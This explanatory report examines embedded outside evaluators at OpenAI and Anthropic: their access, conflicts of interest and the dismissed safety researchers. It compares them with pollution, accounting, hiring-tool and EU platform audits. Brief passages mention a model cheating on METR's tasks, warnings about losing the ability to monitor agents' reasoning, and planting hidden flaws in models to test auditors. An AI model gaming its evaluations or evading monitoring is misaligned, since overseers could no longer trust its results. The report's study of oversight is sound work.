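| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more | Pre-approved researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training and correcting behaviour | – | – | Publishes some findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has unusual rules for talking to OpenAI employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

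One argument for attestation is that employees can be wrong, or can speculate about projects they know little about, and a published report shouldn't treat gossip as fact. A formal statement also commits the company, which would be embarrassed if the statement proved false. A refusal to attest is also informative, because readers know that Apollo asked.

The approved list is harder to defend because an employee with a serious safety concern may not want the company to know about it, and these rules require the company to be involved early. METR asked for private interviews to avoid this.

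### Do OpenAI's terms keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers thought the evaluators did not have enough access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said their access was very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed really able to talk to employees. Her count fits OpenAI's descriptions of the four projects, as thezvi quotes them, in which only Apollo and Transluce get access to researchers "who can provide context". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

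Access to Slack is important because messages between colleagues can reveal concerns that never reached a formal document, whereas documents prepared for an evaluator contain what the company thinks is relevant. An evaluator who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning would probably start with Slack. OpenAI's reluctance is understandable, since Slack is also where a company is most likely to keep trade secrets, personal information and careless remarks that look bad out of context. But ordinary employees can read much of it, and Altman had promised access like theirs.

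thezvi had a broader objection, which is that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed this first among the jobs of an embedded evaluator. It is also close to what the White House accord requires, an outside check on whether a company's controls work as intended. Apollo's fourth claim covers part of that. METR's second assessment would cover it more directly, but the two sides had not yet agreed on its scope.

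OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first task was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, called the task extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. They argued that the new structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on the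 Hugging Face investigation and knew how such arrangements operate. Their dismissal may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, regardless of what the written terms allow.

In its defence, OpenAI says embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and share what it learned, so that the industry could develop good practice. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing safety claims.

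This argument has some merit, because nobody had run a programme of this kind for long and a mistake could expose valuable secrets or weaken security. Anthropic also starts new evaluators on restrictive terms. Its first tier is stricter in one respect than OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, because SecureBio needs approval to publish, whereas Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI's narrow questions may also produce clearer answers than an open-ended review, since a team with only one training run to study can examine it thoroughly.

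The argument is much weaker for METR. By November METR had tested OpenAI's models for years, investigated the company's most serious incident and completed the summer pilot. If a staged start is meant to build trust, METR had already been through several stages. Anthropic had also given METR far wider access a month earlier, so a lack of industry standards did not make such access impossible. The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it should be judged by whether its next agreements add access to Slack, private conversations with staff and a mandate to check the company's own commitments.

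### What embedded work has produced

The embedded programmes have published little so far. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) confirmed in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. But METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report from its team of six. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would end around the turn of the year and Apollo's four months there in about March 2027, if both started when OpenAI announced the agreements.

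METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best indication of what deep access can achieve. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work had started well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relied on internal data the company provided, whereas an embedded evaluator could have looked for the data itself.

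METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before depended on information that no outsider had. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He writes that adding the unreleased models made this argument untenable, and that including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

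What the evaluators learned through this access also seems to have surprised experts. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range starts at 1.3, where his ends, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. If well-informed outsiders were this far off, the public had little chance of estimating the speed-up correctly from system cards.

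The study was less successful as a public document. METR concluded that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop development from accelerating further. This may be its most important finding, because it concerns what happens next, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't see the reasons for it. Scripps News also reports disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. For example, after reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while METR's formal review of the risk report called it plausible that the company had crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders would need the redacted material to decide between these views.

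METR's embedded team may be in a stronger position. McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others go faster, and neither is among the three categories UA.News lists for the new agreement. If that list is complete, and the causes of the speed-up don't count as details of model architecture, Anthropic could not remove the same analysis from a report by the embedded team. If the list only gives examples, the new terms might change very little. METR's first embedded report should make this clearer, especially if METR uses it to dispute a redaction.

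## Can an auditor be independent of the company it examines?

METR takes no money from Anthropic for its embedded work, but Anthropic pays Faculty, the other embedded evaluator it has named. A fee gives an evaluator a reason to judge the company leniently, but an evaluator that refuses the fee may still have other reasons. It may sell the company something else, depend on the company to choose it as an evaluator, or need access again next year, and its staff may have worked at the company or hope to work there.

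Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract to a developer "second-party", to distinguish them from third-party researchers. By this definition, much of what developers call third-party assessment is second-party.

### Fees and other business

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its funders include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, according to CNBC (2026). It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024.

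METR now refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. In an older fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from these employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also listed free use of the companies' models among METR's conflicting incentives. METR still accepts free use for its own research as well as its evaluations, including $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably survive without it, which was much less true in 2024.

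Some evaluators sell their services to developers. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by the preferences of millions of users, began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. By December its sales were running at more than $30 million a year. It says the companies it works with include OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models appear in its public rankings. But LMArena mostly measures how useful a model is, so a biased ranking would probably cost the models' buyers money rather than hide a danger.

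Faculty's position is more awkward because its job is to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said it would pay for this work directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

The fee may matter less than the auditor's other business ties to the company. Accenture owns Faculty. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt the models that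 its subsidiary examines, and a damaging report from Faculty could make those models harder to sell.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this partnership with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture plainly has such business. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, but readers would have no way to tell if it had.

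### Selection, access and staff

Under voluntary agreements, the developer picks its evaluators and can pick different ones next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question was whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

A nonprofit auditor risks losing access to a company, much as a paid auditor risks losing a client. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, yet its investigators admitted that the fear of deterring future invitations had affected their drafting. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. A nonprofit may even depend more on access than a consultancy does on any one client. Accenture would still have plenty of other clients if it lost Anthropic's business,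 whereas METR can't do its deepest work without access to the few companies that build the most capable models.

Staff move between AI companies and the organizations that audit them because that is where the expertise is. Barnes came to evaluation from OpenAI. So did Miles Brundage, who spent seven years there before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes audits but doesn't carry them out. People with this background know what to ask for and where a company might be careless. They may also have friends at the company, or shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator could be assessing a company whose value affects their own wealth. Others may hope for a job there later. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says that if it can't remove a conflict, it discloses it in the affected reports.

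### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on people who stay at the company, because documents usually need someone to explain them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, but much of the dispute is about how employees may talk to outside evaluators.

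Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had supposedly said. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

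Balesni gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its staff.

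OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called them a response to a breach of trust (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but did not publicly explain what else had happened. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

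Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have authorised Korbak to talk to METR but not to share a particular piece of information, and an employee could easily misjudge that limit during a fast investigation. If so, the company needed clearer rules, and it could have given him the details when it dismissed him.

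After the dismissals, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI had not done so by 16 November, when it named METR among the four evaluators for its embedded assessments. But an evaluator with a contract, a laptop and a desk can still learn little if staff are afraid to answer questions.

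### An experiment with pollution auditors

In many industries, companies can hire their own auditors. It is usually hard to tell how much this distorts the results, because nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat.

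From 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times and measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water. The system had formal safeguards. The state regulator certified auditors, renewed their certificates every two years and could strike them off for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

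Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 in the usual system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

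- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the report found.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee stayed the same.

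Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories in the usual system, which gave the researchers two sets of readings from both groups. The first two rows of the table cover particulates, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
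| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% did in the re-checks. Auditors apparently preferred to report readings just under the limit, so that a factory would pass without its results looking suspiciously good.

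The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when someone other than the company they were auditing had assigned and paid them, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest people.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this, and the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters made nearly all the improvement, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities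 in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The second-year bonus probably had its own effect, because the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it started, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fees and do no better work. Even with re-checks, they could still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

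The comparison with AI is imperfect. Pollution auditors check a smokestack's emissions against a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement with the same equipment. The law sets no such limit on how often a model may deceive its users, and competent evaluators can disagree about what to count. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, and a second evaluator could honestly have reported a very different number.

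The misconduct is also different. Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings, and nobody has shown that the leading AI evaluators do anything similar. The worry with AI is more about narrow questions, gentle wording and omitted findings, which are much harder to detect by re-checking. The law also required Gujarat's factories to submit audits, and a regulator could shut them down, whereas an AI developer can usually decline to be examined.

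### Accountants and credit raters

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Koivula and Tlaie write, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to oversee company auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Congress didn't change who chooses or pays the auditor. Even a requirement that companies change auditors periodically failed to pass, although three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of it.

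Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles Andersen's, in that its other business with the company could be worth more than its evaluation work. But Andersen checked accounts against established rules, and its failure came to light when its client ran out of money. AI evaluators have few agreed rules to follow, and a model could be dangerous for years before anything happened to show that an audit was wrong.

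Competition for clients can weaken an auditor's independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. Research described by Duflo and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

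This comparison doesn't fit the present AI field very well. Banks needed a top rating to sell their loans, but a developer can sell a model without any evaluator's approval, so it has little reason to shop around for a lenient evaluator. That would change if the law made a certificate valuable. The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the AI case could be worse than the financial one. The banks understood what they could lose, while AI companies and their customers would not bear all the harm from a disaster. Some customers might prefer a lightly checked model because its developer had concentrated on features.

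### Testing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it. Each leading developer would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per developer in 2025. That would more than cover even a continuous, high-assurance audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars a year.

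Pooling the money stops any single developer from rewarding a favorable report. But the Forum's members are the companies that evaluators would examine, and they could jointly stop contributing if they all disliked the results. Gujarat's experiment doesn't show how serious this risk is, because its central pool came from research funds rather than the factories. A levy set by law would be safer. But a fund that pays for an audit still can't secure access for the evaluators, so METR's main form of dependence would remain.

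If a third party assigns the evaluators and developers must accept them, developers can't choose who evaluates them. It is harder to decide how often the evaluators should change. Koivula and Tlaie want them to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the UK do. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. AI companies are such a setting. METR's work on Anthropic's pilot report helped it spot an omission in the next report that a new evaluator could have missed.

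A ban on auditors doing other business with the companies they audit is the easiest remedy to write down and enforce. It would stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic or OpenAI while it helps to sell their models. The drawback is that it could rule out large consultancies, which have thousands of staff, and the nonprofits are smaller.

Holding evaluators liable is less promising. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, which is hardly a deterrent. A much larger penalty might drive small evaluators out of the field, and none of them could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Koivula and Tlaie would put more of the liability on developers. A company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to want an auditor who finds problems before they cause harm.

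The most ambitious proposal would have governments license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has since promoted its own. In Scholl's summary, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers achieve them. Developers can opt in, and those that are certified get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers, a power that Scholl says Fathom's version leaves out. By autumn 2026, several legislatures had taken up the idea.

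Supporters of licensing want to use private expertise without leaving companies to police themselves. Brundage and colleagues also argue for private auditing, because it would avoid relying entirely on governments for the necessary skill and speed. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that licensing would create a market and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

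Scholl objects that licensing doesn't remove this danger. If developers choose among competing verifiers, they will prefer whichever is quickest and cheapest, so each verifier will check only the legal minimum. The threat of losing a licence may not help much. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and they might be just as reluctant to close one of three or four AI verifiers.

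Gujarat's ordinary audit system is good evidence for Scholl's argument. Its auditors were certified by the state, competed with each other and could lose their certificates, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. A licensing scheme that lets developers choose and pay their verifiers would repeat that design.

Scholl's objection to assigning verifiers at random is less convincing. He argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them improve their methods, but auditors can compete on accuracy instead of price, as Gujarat's did in the second year. Accuracy is difficult to measure in AI audits. Duflo and colleagues cite an economic theory in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government laboratory could similarly train a hidden flaw into a model, give the model to several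 verifiers and pay more to those that find the flaw. This would be a better basis for competition than speed, although planted flaws may not look much like real ones and the test wouldn't show whether a verifier is willing to criticise an important client.

### Are there enough evaluators?

All these remedies require a choice of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Giving each of the six companies that signed the White House accord a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, would take 36 people. That is most of METR's staff, and it would leave few to re-check the teams' work.

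Money is becoming less of a constraint. Besides METR's $71 million, Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. But evaluators need people who understand how developers train and monitor their models, and the developers want to hire the same people. Barnes said that hiring is the main limit on METR's work and that the pay AI companies offer makes it harder. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that the EU's AI Office also lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards. It lists grants of $500,000 and $200,000 for two nonprofits to develop and run tests of whether models manipulate people, so charitable donors are paying for some of the work the regulator needs.

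Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse by excluding many of the people best able to do the work, such as those who have recently worked for a developer, own shares in one or belong to a firm that does other business with one. Brundage proposes "dream teams" of specialists drawn from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Such a team could keep a former OpenAI researcher away from judgements about OpenAI while still using what they know. Organising it would take longer than hiring Faculty, though, and someone other than the developer would have to do it.

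Re-checking a sample of audits would need far fewer people than replacing the whole system. Duflo and colleagues expected re-checks to be weak if companies could still pick their auditors. But they found tentative signs that auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately, even at factories that had chosen and paid them.

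## What did earlier audits of hiring tools and online platforms show about publication?

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence about who should choose and pay auditors, but it is little help in deciding what to publish because its factories sent their audits to a regulator. Audits of hiring software and large online platforms are more useful for that decision. Two hiring-software companies published audits voluntarily, New York City required employers to post summaries, and the European Union required the largest platforms to publish full reports, with redactions.

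### Two companies that volunteered

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. It hired its own auditors, according to HireVue's *Industry leadership*. One was ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her book on the harms of algorithms.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software ranked the candidates. Those at the top got an interview, those at the bottom got a rejection, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms and that the use was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. The audit left out the custom assessments HireVue builds for particular clients, and ORCAA relied on the company's own account of which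 fixes it had made.

The audit led to at least one useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", so HireVue began scoring those answers automatically too.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this conclusion in a press release that called the audited assessment "a representative use case", which is nearly the opposite of ORCAA's wording. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that three technology and business publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had made the report public, that the press release specified the scenario, and that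 ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use.

HireVue's defence is partly right, since critics could compare the press release with the report only because HireVue had published both. But most people who hear about an audit never open the report, and HireVue's press release gave them a broader assurance than ORCAA had given.

pymetrics, which screens job candidates with psychological games, agreed to much better publication terms. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the audit that researchers at Northeastern University carried out in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and the university received all the money before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers could publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential,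 and the team posted the contract and budget online.

The researchers confirmed that the software tested models for bias in the way pymetrics claimed. They tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the training data, and failed. They also found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without running the tests. pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this, which the researchers considered reasonable.

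*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well. The contract deserves the praise, but the audit was narrow. The researchers had agreed not to question the company's definition of fairness, and they did not test for bias against combined groups such as Black women. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the audit paper, although it states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

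Neither audit examined whether the software picks people who will do the job well. A rejected applicant might reasonably want to know this, but even an auditor with the right to publish everything can only publish what the audit examined.

### New York's impact ratios

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates that they use the tool.

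The summaries report an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that considers 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

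US regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only disclosure, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Missing data can also make the ratio less certain than it looks. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 and their ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced them all instead, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6. Women would then be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. These cases are extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.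 Using the same worst-case method, they calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

### Employers that posted nothing

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured how many employers had posted audits. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search like job seekers. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

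Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not call this widespread noncompliance, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges for itself whether this describes its hiring, so two employers could use identical software and correctly reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

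An employer with no visible audit might therefore have no such tool, or have one that it considers exempt. It might not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or commissioned one and hidden the result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify any that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". According to Dye's theory, these conditions allow companies with bad results to hide among those with none.

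There is some evidence that employers hid unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the students began searching, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

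Employers had a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. A low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's fine was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. The legal risk may have grown since then. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows claims based on a discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. But the same law makes it riskier to use a tool without checking it.

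The later collection by Gerchick and colleagues suggests that many employers published results that might have created legal risk for them. Of the 116 audits they gathered, all published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, since one audit contains many ratios and most of them can be high.

### What the summaries were worth

Posted audits often revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a summary might include few or none of an employer's own applicants. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of real hiring records, and in some cases the applicants' scores were random numbers. Employers also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

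Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor whose advertising resembled the kind HireVue was criticised for. The vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as the researchers could tell, the public version of the audit did not even report how many applicants were in each group.

The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP also depended on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

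DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Better enforcement would help with visibly defective audits, but less with employers that post nothing, unless DCWP starts checking their claims to be exempt.

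### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform hires the auditor, usually a large professional-services firm. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok (*Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026).

The auditor examines whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act, such as explaining its decisions to remove posts. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three opinions the Act allows: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. Each platform publishes the auditor's report, an assessment of the risks the platform poses, and an account of how it is carrying out the auditor's recommendations.

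Article 42 of the Act lets platforms redact confidential information from these documents, along with material that could weaken their security, endanger public security or harm users. They must send the complete report to the European Commission and their national regulator, with reasons for each removal. Some platforms have used this power. For example, *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites an EY report on Pinterest whose file name ends "with Redactions".

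The rule gives officials more information than the public gets, and they can be reluctant to share it. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission refused a journalist's request for X's risk assessment because it presumed that such reports should stay confidential. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled that the Commission should have examined the document itself. The Commission could apply the same presumption to an audit report, though this case did not concern one.

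Auditors have published unfavorable findings. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits, but KPMG, as one of the auditors, has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| | First round (2023/24) | Second round (2024/25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
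| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 of the 23 reports were negative overall. Only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion.

The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing platforms. An auditor can give a negative overall opinion to a platform that has met most of its obligations, so a few late notices and a serious failure can lead to the same opinion. Auditors also handled ongoing investigations differently. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because the Commission was still investigating X. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion because of ongoing investigations.

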